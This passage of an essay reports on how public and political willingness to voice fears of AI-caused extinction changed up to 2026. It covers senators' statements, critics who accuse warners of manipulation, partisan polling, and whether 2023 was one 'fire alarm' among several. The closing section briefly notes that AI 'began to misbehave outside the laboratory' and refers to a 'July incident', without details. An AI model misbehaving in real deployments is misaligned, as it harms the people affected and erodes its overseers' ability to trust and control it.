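Nobody seems to have asked Americans year after year whether they would feel foolish saying that AI might kill everyone, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Powerful people now say such things more easily than they did in 2023. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. In 2023, Schumer had asked his guests for their estimates of doom, but by 2026 senators were offering their own opinions.

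The scorn has not disappeared. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, granted that anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days of conversation since Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible". The science writer Philip Ball (2026) went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

Coxon also faced personal criticism. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, accepted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) portrayed him as a long-time "doomer" who had joined the industry and then chosen his moment to go public, with help from an organised network.

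The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of personal attacks and called his public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker denied attacking anyone and said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous.

These critics often suspect that a person who voices the fear is manipulating others or has been taken in by a company's marketing. They seldom treat the fear as merely childish. In 2017, Yudkowsky thought people were afraid of looking stupid or frightened. The embarrassment of being suspected of manipulation or gullibility may be harder to remove, because each new warning from inside an AI company gives a suspicious listener more reason to think the companies want people to be afraid. A famous scientist can ignore the suspicion, but a Reddit user who doesn't want to be called a shill may well keep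 quiet.

Party politics could make it even harder to express concern about AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A Republican who agrees with Senator Cruz can therefore expect less sympathy from friends than a Democrat can, even though Cruz has stated his view publicly.

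### One alarm or several?

Few AI risk writers have revisited the question of whether 2023 was a fire alarm. When Mowshowitz called the July incident a fire alarm, he did not mention any earlier one, but he may have been using the phrase loosely. Lichtenberg, who writes about business rather than AI risk, counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement in a series that began with Hinton's departure in 2023.

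No prominent writer is known to have called 2023 a false start. Lambert comes closest with his image of damp matches, but it understates that year's effect. Pew's figures show that general unease jumped in 2023 and never fell back, so the public was already more uneasy in 2024 than it had been in 2022. People who raised the alarm later also built on the events of 2023. Alfour, for example, was still showing lawmakers the extinction statement more than two years after its publication.

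The evidence fits a series of alarms better than a single one. Concern about extinction rose with ChatGPT, fell when chatbots were making mistakes such as recommending glue, and rose again as AI improved and began to misbehave outside the laboratory. The participant who drew the parallel with Covid-19 had expected roughly this pattern of spikes. Polls taken in September 2026 can't show whether the latest spike will fade like the first, and if Christiano is right about the next three years, there may not be time for it to fade.
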